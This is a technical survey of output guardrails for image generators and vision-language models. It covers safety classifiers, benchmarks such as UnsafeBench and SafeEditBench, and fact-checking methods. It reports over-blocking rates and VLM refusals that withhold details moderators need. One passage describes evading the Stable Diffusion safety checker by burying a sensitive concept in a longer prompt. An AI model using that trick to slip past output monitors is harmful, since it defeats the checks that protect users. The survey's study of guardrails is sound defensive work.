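# Output guardrails for image generators and large vision models

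## How text guardrails work and what they assume about the output

An output guardrail is software that checks what an AI model has produced before anyone receives it. It can pass the output, block it, change it, or make the model try again. Developers built most guardrails for language models, whose output is text. Image generators, which turn a text prompt or an existing picture into a new picture, also need checks because they can produce violent scenes, diagrams with factual errors, or pictures unrelated to the product they run in. Whether text guardrails can handle these cases depends on which properties of text they rely on.

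Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs, outputs or both and determines whether and how to act on the risks in them. This definition includes prompt filters, which check only the request. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the example of a media generation agent that receives a benign prompt and still produces an inappropriate image or video. A prompt filter cannot catch this because it never checks the output. A published score for a "guardrail model" may still cover only prompts. Artificial Analysis ran its models on 7,232 prompts and left the assistant's response empty.

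Safety training changes the model's weights to make harmful outputs rarer, which requires a training run and access to the model. A guardrail leaves the model unchanged, but it can work only with what the model outputs. This restricts guardrails more for some image generators than for most language models.

Guardrails make two kinds of error. A missed violation is an output that breaks the content policy (the deployer's written rules on which outputs are not allowed) and gets through. A false block is an acceptable output that the guardrail stops; papers also call it a false positive, a false rejection or over-refusal. Avoiding only one kind of error is trivial, since a guardrail that blocks everything misses no violations. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guard "exact" only if it avoids both.

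Real guards miss some unsafe answers and flag some safe ones. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on BeaverTails, a public set of chatbot answers with harm labels. Llama Guard 4, a current guard model from Meta, flagged 78.8% of the unsafe answers by their sixth sentence and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the safe ones at some point. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5, prompted to act as a guard, reached 92.8% and 24.6%. When violations are rare, most of the answers a guardrail blocks may be harmless. If one answer in a hundred were unsafe (an invented figure, for illustration), then out of 10,000 answers, Llama Guard 4 would catch about 79 of the 100 unsafe ones and block about 630 safe ones, while GPT-5.5 would catch about 93 and block more than 2,400.

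### Four kinds of text check

The most common check is the policy classifier, a model that takes in an output and returns a label for whether it breaks the policy, and under which rule. Its modern form goes back to December 2023, when Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned Meta's small Llama 2 language model for the job. The classifier's input has four parts:

- a numbered list of forbidden categories, with a plain description of what falls inside each;
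- an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's;
- the conversation itself;
- the format for the verdict.

The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token and, if unsafe, lists the numbers of the broken rules. The probability of that first token serves as a score, and a deployer can set a threshold on it to balance missed violations against false blocks.

The written list was the important new feature, because it lets a deployer change the policy without training a new model. To make the classifier depend on the list, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from the list in some training examples and changed the label to "safe". On responses from their own test set, the model scored 0.953 (area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect), against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. That comparison favours Llama Guard, since the test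 followed Llama Guard's own policy. On OpenAI's data set, which contains only prompts, Llama Guard scored slightly lower than OpenAI's service, 0.847 against 0.856. The original Llama Guard is now outdated. Its counterparts in 2026 include Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes whatever policy the deployer supplies at run time.

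A policy classifier has little to offer against an answer that is harmless and wrong. For that there is the fact check, and most current versions descend from a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, devised to grade language models. It splits a response into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. It retrieves passages from a reference such as Wikipedia, and a second model tests whether those passages support each claim. If *A* is the set of atomic claims in a response *y*, and *C* is the reference, the score is the supported share:

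f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

Sentences proved too coarse a unit for checking facts, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Whole responses are coarser still. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that when a checker scores a response as one unit, the correct text around an isolated error hides it.

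Even current models make errors in the last step, checking one claim against one document. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 human-labelled claims to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only a label and a probability. The two had almost the same balanced accuracy (73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev), but Astra approved 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev approved 23.2%. In a guardrail, each of these approvals would be a missed violation, so balanced accuracy alone doesn't show how many violations a model misses.

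Some deployers want outputs to be on topic as well as harmless and true. A bank's chatbot, for example, should talk about banking. Checks for this limit outputs to a target domain, the set of outputs the deployer wants. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an early toolkit from 2023, let developers write permitted dialogue paths in a small programming language called Colang. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the toolkit turns the user's message into a vector (a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together), finds the nearest stored examples and follows the path attached to them. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which is in current use, offers "denied topics" instead. The AWS documentation page *Create your guardrail* gives the example of a banking assistant that avoids illegal investment advice. Neither approach has a proven limit on how often off-topic answers get through. VALID, a method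 that compares the probabilities two models assign to the same answer, tries to provide one.

The simplest checks test the output's form. Guardrails AI, another early toolkit, compares an output with a specification of its structure and data types, and prompts the model to try again if the output doesn't match. Bedrock's word filters block exact matches from a list. Amer and colleagues show that a simple program can scan any text once and decide without error whether it contains a banned phrase. But if a model can produce every possible string, no program can block all false sentences of arithmetic while passing all true ones.

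Amazon's documentation for Bedrock Guardrails describes only the content filters, which are policy classifiers for categories such as hate and violence, as covering images. It describes the topic, word, grounding and logic checks in terms of text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) dates the general release of the image filters to 28 March 2025.

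### What the checks take for granted

Why the others stayed behind has something to do with four conveniences of text.

A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Every copy of a banned word is identical, so a program can search for it. The model also produces tokens in reading order, so a guard can usually interpret a finished sentence before the model writes the next one. SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, holds each new sentence in a buffer, checks it while the main model writes the next one, and releases it to the user if it passes. In their tests, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. They argue that guards which judge every token separately make unstable decisions, because a fragment of a sentence carries too little meaning. The sentence is therefore probably a more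 useful unit to check than the token.

Some text checks assume that an answer can be split into claims and each claim checked separately. FActScore also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that all claims count equally, and that the reference does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions. AWS Bedrock's logic checks use a language model to translate each answer into formal logic before testing it against rules, so the answer must contain statements to translate. Checking claims separately can miss errors in how they combine, even in text. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about the ambiguous name Dick Hanley that gets a perfect score because Wikipedia supports every atomic claim, although the paragraph as a whole misleads the reader. This weakness is probably greater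 for pictures, which convey a great deal through arrangement.

**A probability for every token.** At each step a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the entire output *y* for a prompt *x*:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Guardrails use two kinds of probability. Llama Guard's score is the probability of the guard's own verdict. This score also works for images, because a guard that takes an image as input can still give its verdict in words. Methods such as VALID need the probability of the output itself, under the model that produced it or a comparison model. A deployer cannot count on having that even for text. For example, OpenAI's interface rejects requests for GPT-6 Astra's token probabilities, according to do Rosario and Atef.

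**Parts that come out cleanly.** A text guardrail can repair an output by removing pieces. Bedrock masks personal details and leaves the rest. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each claim *c* in the answer to a question *x* against the retrieved documents *d*,

R(c) = max over d of [sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)]₊

where sim is the similarity of two sentence vectors and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The system then filters out claims that fall below a threshold, which it has calibrated on labelled examples. (The score measures closeness of topic, so a single wrong digit may hardly move it.) Deletion is less clean than it looks, though. In the FActScore study, annotators marked 14% of the facts from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as irrelevant, mostly because they depended on an earlier fact that had turned out to be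 unsupported. Remove a false claim that someone won a prize, and the sentence about the ceremony hangs in the air. Still, the remaining text is readable, and a second pass can remove the leftovers.

### What vision models hand to a checker

"Large vision model" covers systems with three different kinds of output. Image generators produce pictures. Vision-language models (VLMs) take in images and text and answer in text, such as a description of a photograph. Other models mark up an image with boxes around objects, masks showing the exact pixels of a tumour or a road, or a depth value for every point. A VLM's answer has all the conveniences of text, but it now has to be checked against an image. A mask has hardly any of those conveniences, because it contains no words and consists of one implicit claim per pixel.

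The data a checker can inspect depends on how the image generator works. A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step, a neural network takes the noisy array and an encoded form of the prompt and estimates which part of the array is noise. The program subtracts some of that estimate and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. Most diffusion models do this on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the picture, and a separate decoder turns the final latent into pixels. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the latent for a 512 × 512 picture was a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, one forty-eighth as many numbers as in the picture itself. Flow-matching models are closely related but learn a direction in which to move the array instead of learning the noise, which makes little difference to a checker.

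The operator of a diffusion model can inspect the latent after every step and decode the network's current guess at the finished picture. Early guesses are blurry but cover the entire canvas, so halfway through, the whole picture is still rough and no part of it is equivalent to the completed sentence that SentGuard releases. The process also doesn't produce a probability along the way. Researchers can estimate the likelihood of a whole picture under a diffusion model, but this takes extra computation and approximations.

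An autoregressive image generator works more like a language model. A previously trained encoder represents each small region of an image by an entry, or token, from a fixed codebook. The generator predicts these tokens one after another, each with a probability, and a decoder turns the completed grid into pixels. The checker therefore has access to ordered, discrete tokens and the product of probabilities given above. (Some designs predict a coarse version of the whole picture before finer ones, and some predict continuous numbers, which have a probability density instead of a probability.) But the checker doesn't get the meaning of the image from these tokens. A token may represent a patch of pale texture that occurs in skin, sand and paper, so a list of banned tokens would accomplish nothing.

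People outside the company that runs an image generator usually receive only the finished pixels. Amer and colleagues' impossibility result applies to models that can produce any string of any length. If length is limited, the forbidden outputs form a finite set, so an exact guard exists in principle. The same is true for pictures of a fixed size. In practice this doesn't help, because the number of possible 1024 × 1024 colour pictures has about 7.6 million digits, and nobody has a definition of "a picture of a weapon" that a program could apply to each of them without error.

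### The ethanol poster

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot and an image generator for "a poster explaining the ethanol molecule". The chatbot returns a short paragraph saying that ethanol has two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, that one of the hydrogens is bonded to the oxygen, and that the liquid boils at about 78 °C. The image generator returns a ball-and-stick drawing with a title and some labels.

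A policy classifier that accepts images can use the same list of categories and return the same kind of label for the drawing as Llama Guard returns for the paragraph. Both outputs should pass. The more likely mistake is a false block, if the policy has a rule about alcohol and the generator has put a bottle in the corner of the drawing.

The fact check starts by splitting the paragraph into about five claims, each of which can be checked against a reference. The drawing has no sentences to split, so something must first describe it in statements about how many balls of each colour there are and which ones the sticks join. A VLM can attempt this, but it may add its own mistakes to the generator's. It also has to describe how the atoms are arranged, not just how many there are. Dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature, has the same two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen as ethanol, but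 arranged differently, so a checker that only counted atoms would approve a drawing of the wrong substance.

If a school has limited the product to chemistry, a classifier can identify a drawing's topic about as easily as a paragraph's. A proven limit is harder to obtain because it requires the probability of the output, which a diffusion model does not provide.

An image's file type and dimensions are easy to verify exactly, perhaps easier than anything in a paragraph of text. A banned word is harder to detect in an image than in text, because software has to recognise the letters before it can compare the word with a list. This may fail if the lettering is misshapen or if there is too much of it. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* states that the filter evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image, a limit that a dense classroom poster could exceed.

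Text guardrails also assume that an error can be removed without damaging the rest of the output. If a chatbot gives the wrong boiling point for a compound, the guardrail can cut that claim and the rest of the paragraph still reads properly. Cutting an extra hydrogen atom out of a drawing of a molecule leaves a blank patch at the end of a bond. The generator then has to repaint the area or start again, and the new picture has to go back through every check.

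## Classifying a finished image against a content policy

The policy classifier needs less change than any other text guardrail to work on images, because its verdict can be text whatever kind of output it checks. Developers have adapted it in two ways. Some use a vision-language model to describe the image, then pass the description to an ordinary text guard. Others train a guard that takes the image itself as input. Most recent guards take the image directly, probably because descriptions tend to leave out details a guard needs.

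### What a description loses

*Moderator* (2024), a system for policing image generators, includes a simple caption-based check. CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with text, supplies a caption for the generated image. A language model then rates the likely harm from the caption alone, considering whether the image could frighten viewers, defame someone, spread bad behaviour, infringe copyright or harm children. It can therefore flag a copied cartoon character only if the caption names the character.

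When one model describes the image in text and a text guard checks the description, developers can reuse an existing guard and its written policy, and a human reviewer can read the description afterwards. But the errors of the two models compound. For example, if descriptions mentioned the violation in a hypothetical 90% of violating images, and the guard caught 90% of the violations mentioned, the pipeline would catch only 81%.

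Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give examples in *VModA* of how descriptions fail. When they asked a VLM to describe a pornographic image in detail, it listed a pink headscarf, brown trousers, plants and fences, but left out the harmful content. When they asked whether another image broke a rule against pornography, it declined to answer. They attribute the omissions to image encoders that respond more to the overall scene than to small regions, and the refusals to safety training that discourages a model from discussing the content a moderator needs to know about.

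Safety training can also soften a description without causing a refusal. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR, had the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL caption about 100,000 unsafe images. The captions typically omitted explicit details, so a second, more permissive model put them back. A guard trained on the restored captions scored 0.670 on UnsafeBench, a public set of labelled images, against 0.532 for a guard trained without this step. These are F1 scores:

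F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of blocked images that break the policy. Recall is the share of violating images that the guard blocks, so one minus recall is the share it misses. The captions in this experiment were training data, but a text guard given the softened ones would lack the same details.

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, found that a VLM's wrong verdicts often went with captions that had missed something. One caption overlooked a prohibition sign that changed the meaning of a religious image, and another overlooked a man's hand on a woman's legs. Their own guard looks up similar past cases, and it can search for them by caption or by image. With the same similarity threshold, searching by caption raised F1 by 0.170 over a model without past cases, and searching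 by image raised it by 0.214. (The two searches use different encoders, so the captions may not account for the whole gap.)

VModA first has a VLM check the whole picture, enlarged regions of it and any text in it. If the VLM finds no violation, it describes the objects, then what they are doing, then any symbolism, and a language model judges all the descriptions together. To get around refusals, the system samples ten answers to a question and has another model merge the useful ones. A single positive at any stage flags the image, which reduces missed violations but wrongly blocks more images.

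On a test set of 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images, VModA with the open model MiniCPM-V missed 0.3% of the pornographic images. Its precision of 0.932 implies that it also blocked about 7% of the neutral ones. Microsoft's commercial moderation service blocked about as many neutral images but missed 3.1% of the pornographic ones. The gap was far wider on 300 video frames of school bullying, where VModA with OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 95% and Microsoft's service flagged 6%. But every frame in that test counted as a violation, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

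Giving the picture directly to the model avoids losing detail in a written description, but attaching an image encoder to a safe language model doesn't produce an image guard. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) traces the problem to hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. In the layers that trigger a refusal, a toxic picture's hidden states poorly match those of a text with the same content, so the safety mechanism fails for the picture. Adding the text's hidden states to the picture's made the models considerably safer. A deployer can't count on having such a text for every picture, so the guard needs training on pictures.

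### Checkers built on image embeddings

The early image checkers had no written policy. The best known is the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, whose steps *DiffGuard* (2024) sets out. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Because CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, a picture's embedding lies close to the embedding of a text that fits it. The checker measures closeness by cosine similarity,

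cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

where v is the picture's embedding and c is the embedding of a forbidden concept. It repeats this for 17 fixed concepts, each with its own threshold t, and blacks out the picture if

cos(v, c_j) > t_j for any j from 1 to 17.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, count 20 concepts, among them "nude", "sex" and "porn". (The released code holds three extra embeddings that make the other thresholds stricter when they match.)

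This policy is more rigid than Llama Guard's list of plain-language rules. To add a rule, a deployer has to compute another embedding and find a threshold for it, and they cannot write in an exception for a medical textbook. The checker also reduces the whole picture to one embedding, on which a small offending detail may have little effect. *DiffGuard* describes how a user can exploit the similarity score by burying the sensitive concept in a longer prompt, which lowers the score until the picture passes.

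Q16, another CLIP-based classifier, compares each picture with two text embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. Its developers tuned both embeddings on real photographs. NudeNet detects only nudity, and its developers trained it from scratch on labelled photographs. Both tools are old, but researchers still use them to score new systems. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), for instance, uses Q16 together with NudeNet at a confidence threshold of 0.6. Any error these classifiers make affects the published safety figures of the image generator under test.

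Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to measure those errors, especially on generated images. They took real images from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, and generated ones from Lexica, an online gallery of AI images. They labelled each image as safe or unsafe using the 11 categories in OpenAI's policy for its DALL·E image generator, which range from hate and violence to deception and spam. This left 10,146 usable images, about half of them generated. Besides the classifiers above, they tested NSFW Detector and MultiHeaded, which both run a small trained classifier on CLIP's embeddings, and GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images.

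| Classifier | Category | F1 on real images | F1 on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16 | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4V | Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4V | Hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |

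MultiHeaded is the exception in the table, and its developers trained it only on generated images. Generated images therefore don't seem inherently harder to classify. The problem is more likely that NudeNet, NSFW Detector and Q16 were trained on photographs and then tested on generated images.

Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the misclassified generated images were in artistic styles or made up of small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly, applied an oil-painting style at increasing strengths, and rearranged them into grids of up to 16 tiles. After they discarded variants whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the number of tiles increased. The sample is small, but the subject of each picture stayed the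 same, so style and layout probably explain the drop.

An F1 score can hide whether a classifier tends to miss violations or to flag safe images. On hateful images, Q16 missed 30.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 16.6% of safe images, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. A deployer might prefer either model, depending on whether missing hate symbols or angering users with wrongful flags is the bigger problem. Both models missed the same 58 hateful images, including some with tattooed swastikas.

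### Guards that take the policy as input

GPT-4V's scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Qu and colleagues asked it only to classify an image as safe or unsafe, its overall F1 was 0.61. Two prompts that included the category's definition, one of which also told the model to set aside its own idea of safety, raised F1 to 0.68 and 0.71. A model that responds to a written definition fits Llama Guard's design better than a set of fixed embeddings does. But GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost about $20 to classify 1,000 images, so there was still a use for smaller VLMs trained for the task.

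LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest counterpart to the original Llama Guard. It takes an image and a policy and returns a safety rating, the category concerned and a written rationale. Human experts labelled the training images in the same form. The models have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. According to Piao and colleagues, a deployer can exempt one of LlavaGuard's nine categories or adjust the rules inside it but can't add a tenth.

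Google's ShieldGemma 2 is a 4-billion-parameter image classifier built on its open model Gemma 3. In *ShieldGemma 2*, Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) devised a pipeline that generates deliberately difficult training images, which should help with the gap between photographs and generated pictures. They report superior results on internal and external tests. Piao and colleagues found weaker performance when they ran the classifier on UnsafeBench with OpenAI's policy in the prompt. Its overall F1 was 0.473, with 0.729 for sexual content and 0.150 for self-harm. InstructBLIP, an older general-purpose VLM with no guard training, scored 0.559 overall.

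SafeVision (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) works in two modes. One returns only a label, in about 0.07 seconds per image, and the other adds an explanation and takes about 0.3 seconds. To add a category, a deployer writes a definition, which a language model turns into a structured policy, and provides a few worked examples in text. The deployer doesn't need new images, which helps when the forbidden material is hard or illegal to collect.

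To train SafeVision, Xu and colleagues filtered a large set of web images, keeping an image only if four VLMs agreed that it belonged to its category. They generated six question-and-answer pairs for each image, because models that learn from a single pair tend to stop following the policy. They then trained the model, had GPT-4o examine the model's mistakes and amend the policy where a category was missing, filtered the data again, and repeated the cycle.

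On a test set from the same pipeline, the 8-billion-parameter SafeVision had an accuracy of 0.920, compared with 0.834 for GPT-4o and 0.727 for a 34-billion-parameter LlavaGuard. That set excluded images on which the four VLMs disagreed, so it may lack the hardest cases. On UnsafeBench, which other people collected, SafeVision had a smaller lead over GPT-4o, with 0.714 against 0.703. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about images, scored 0.484. Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed violations from false blocks.

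LlavaGuard scored zero on two of Xu and colleagues' smaller tests, one of weapons and one of hangings. Random guessing would do better, which suggests that the model never returned the expected category. Its accuracy on a test of sexual content, however, was 0.921. A policy in the prompt apparently has little effect when it requires something outside the categories a guard has learned.

### What happens when the policy changes

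Piao and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeEditBench, to isolate this problem. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, changing only the offending part. A weapon might become a camera, for example. Google's Gemini wrote five policies of increasing strictness, and human annotators labelled the same 62 pairs under each. The most permissive policy, L1, allows every image in the set. The strictest, L5, forbids 59% of them and treats even a couple embracing as a violation. Since the images are the same under every policy, a guard can do well on all five only by applying the policy in the prompt.

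Piao and colleagues used the benchmark to compare two ways of training a guard. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a model answer for each image, and training makes every word of that answer more probable. In the form of reinforcement learning they chose, the model writes several answers to the same image and policy, a program checks each verdict against the label, and training makes the better answers more probable. Because the model learns from its own wording, this method should disturb its other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does.

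QwenGuard, a relative of LlavaGuard built on a Qwen model, was trained with supervised fine-tuning. Piao and colleagues used the same data to train Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning. The last column below relies on L1 allowing everything, which makes every block under it a false block.

| Model | LlavaGuard's own test | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench, five policies | False blocks under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
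| Qwen2.5-VL, no guard training | 0.571 | 0.417 | 0.487 | 53% |
| QwenGuard, supervised | 0.846 | 0.436 | 0.328 | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning, same data | 0.718 | 0.624 | 0.456 | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning, edited pairs | not given | not given | 0.494 | 46% |

Supervised training gave the best result on the policy the model had learned but the worst when the policy changed. It also made QwenGuard worse at general image understanding. The model averaged 0.360 on four tests of this ability, against 0.569 for the Qwen model without this training, and it answered a multiple-choice question about the number of oncoming cars in a street with a safety assessment.

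Reinforcement learning avoided this damage and greatly improved the score on UnsafeBench. But on the changed policies, the resulting guard was slightly worse than the model with no guard training. Only the version trained on edited pairs scored higher than that model, and a lead of less than 0.01 means very little with 62 pairs. A guard that blocks 46% of the images under a policy that permits all of them is also not following that policy well.

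In a further experiment, Piao and colleagues trained models on one policy at a time and tested them on all five. Supervised training on L1 made the model classify every image as safe and score zero on the other four policies. Reinforcement learning on L1 kept the scores on the other policies near their old level, but only because the model had learned little from the training. It still blocked half the images under L1 itself.

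The advantage disappears for models trained on L4 or L5. On the four policies not used in training, the L4 models averaged 0.442 with supervised training and 0.437 with reinforcement learning, compared with 0.439 for the untrained model. The L5 models averaged 0.435 and 0.426, compared with 0.441 for the untrained model. These averages are simple means of the published scores and mix accuracy for L1 with F1 for the other policies. So there is good evidence that reinforcement learning preserves general ability, but only weak evidence that it teaches a guard to apply an unfamiliar policy.

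### Deciding by comparison with earlier cases

Yang and colleagues handle changing policies differently, by giving their guard a similar past case along with the new image. Each stored precedent contains an image, a caption, the correct label, a reason and the policy that applied.

The system builds its store from a small number of labelled images. A VLM captions each image, gives a verdict and explains it, and no human writes or checks the explanations. If the verdict matches the label, the case goes into the store. If it doesn't, the model reviews its caption for objects it missed or misidentified, writes a new one and judges the image again. The case is then stored if the new verdict matches the label.

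The guard captions each new image, finds the most similar stored image by CLIP embedding, and adds that case's policy and reason to the prompt as a precedent. The prompt then doesn't have to contain every policy, and including them all tends to lower accuracy. GPT-4o's F1 on UnsafeBench was 0.712 when the prompt contained only the relevant policy and 0.584 when it contained all 11. With precedents, the scores were 0.771 and 0.726, respectively. The store drew on only 16 labelled images per policy, which a deployer could realistically collect.

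Yang and colleagues also tested how well each guard adapts to a new category. They trained it on ten of UnsafeBench's eleven categories, gave it 16 images from the remaining one and measured its performance on that category. They repeated this for every category.

| Guard | Precision | Recall | Missed violations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's method | 0.784 | 0.359 | 64% | 0.492 |
| Precedents | 0.672 | 0.647 | 35% | 0.659 |

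Precedents nearly halved the missed violations, but the share of blocked images that were acceptable rose from 22% to about 33%. Many deployers would accept that tradeoff, but a guard that misses a third of the violations in a new category still needs human review.

### Whether the stated reasons match the picture

Developers often present these guards as models that reason, and some now train them on written reasoning. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that GuardReasoner-VL was trained on 123,000 samples containing 631,000 reasoning steps, or about five per sample. A stated reason is useful to a reviewer if it refers to something in the picture and the verdict depended on it. There is little evidence on whether the guards' stated reasons meet either condition.

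Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each model's explanations from 0 to 10 for precision, conciseness and consistency with the image. SafeVision averaged 8.99, GPT-4o 8.04 and LlavaGuard 5.66. GPT-4o was the only grader, and it may miss the same details as the models it graded.

SafeVision's two modes allow a rough test of whether the verdict depends on the explanation. Across six tests of single categories, its average accuracy was 0.891 with an explanation and 0.891 without one. Writing out a reason therefore made no difference to how often the model was right. Its training also favours the verdict. In one stage, Xu and colleagues used the loss

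loss = Σ M_t L_t / Σ M_t

where L_t is the ordinary training loss for token t and M_t is a weight. They gave the tokens of the verdict a higher weight than those of the explanation. In Piao and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the reward likewise comes from the safe or unsafe label, so a correct verdict with an invented reason earns as much as one with a sound reason.

There is direct evidence that a VLM can affirm something that isn't visible. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) breaks a rule into yes-or-no questions and scores each answer as

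score = p("Yes") / (p("Yes") + p("No"))

If an image shows a person with a bare chest, the model might give a high score to "yes" when asked whether the buttocks are unclothed, even when clothes cover them fully. The paper attributes this to the two often occurring together in training images. Its remedy is to ask the same question again without the image, or with the central region removed, and accept the "yes" only if the score falls far enough. This tests whether the answer depends on the picture, which a fluent rationale alone can't show. The edited pairs in SafeEditBench could serve a similar purpose, since a guard that flags an image because of a gun should stop flagging it when the gun is replaced with a camera.

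### Art, medicine and unfamiliar cultures

Newer guards may have narrowed the gap on generated images. SafeVision was trained mainly on web images, yet its accuracy was 0.913 on a hand-labelled set in which 2,213 of the 2,863 images were generated. An overall score can still hide a weak category. GPT-4V's overall F1 was almost the same for real and generated images (0.712 and 0.707), but its score for hate was less than half as high on generated images.

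Art is hard to classify partly because policies treat it differently. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in a painting, and they count it as unsafe. One of SafeEditBench's policies allows unsettling pictures that are clearly works of art. Some of the errors on art would therefore be correct under another policy, and a deployer could prevent these errors by writing a clearer rule, provided the guard follows it.

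The same SafeEditBench policy exempts medical illustrations and surgical videos for teaching. It is unclear how well guards apply such an exemption, because neither SafeEditBench nor SafeVision's tests have a separate score for medical pictures. UnsafeBench has a health category, but it covers forbidden health content, so a good score there is little evidence that a guard would allow a slide from a surgeon's lecture. The error with the bare-chested person suggests that guards could wrongly block many clinical photographs.

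There are also no published scores for unfamiliar cultures. A swastika can be a Nazi emblem or a Hindu, Buddhist or Jain religious symbol, and a guard has to distinguish them by their surroundings. Dataset labels are also uncertain. Qu and colleagues labelled all of UnsafeBench within their own team, and their agreement was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bao and colleagues found inconsistent or disputable labels in five public sets of unsafe images and sent corrections to the maintainers, two of whom have confirmed the changes so far.

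## Checking whether a picture gets the facts right

A policy classifier would pass a drawing of ethanol with seven hydrogen atoms instead of six, because the drawing is harmless. To catch the mistake, a guardrail needs a fact check. FActScore checks text by looking up the claims in it, but a picture has no list of claims to look up. The checker therefore has to work out from the prompt what a correct picture must show, then look for those things in the picture.

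FActScore gives full marks to an answer with only two claims if both are true. A picture checker instead measures the share of requirements on its list that the picture meets. It therefore penalises omissions, which FActScore doesn't, but it misses any error that the list doesn't cover. If the generator adds a label with the wrong boiling point to the ethanol drawing, a list about atoms and bonds won't catch it.

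*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the prompt from factuality. A triangular clock is unfaithful if the prompt specified an oval one. A laser beam that enters a block of glass at an angle without bending is a factual error, even if the prompt never mentioned refraction. Researchers built checks for faithfulness first, and the newer checks for facts reuse most of their method.

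### Questions drawn from the prompt

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares a picture with its prompt using a set of questions. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, extracts the elements of a prompt, such as "photo", "three" and "dogs" from "A photo of three dogs". It then writes two questions about each element. For "three", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the numbers one to four as choices. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the system drops any question on which the two models disagree. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found 7 unreasonable.

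A visual question-answering (VQA) model, which takes a picture and a question as input, then answers from the generated picture. For a prompt T, a picture I and N questions, the score is the share of matching answers:

faithfulness(T, I) = (number of questions answered from I as T requires) / N

Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation with human judgments of 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the picture. A failed question also shows what went wrong, which a single similarity score can't. The generators of the time did well on colour and material but poorly on counting and spatial relations, which make up most of a drawing of a molecule.

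VQAScore, from 2024, needs only one question. As Lim, Ham and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAGER*, it rewrites the whole prompt as a yes-or-no question q(T) and uses the probability that the VQA model answers "yes":

VQAScore(T, I) = p("Yes" | I, q(T))

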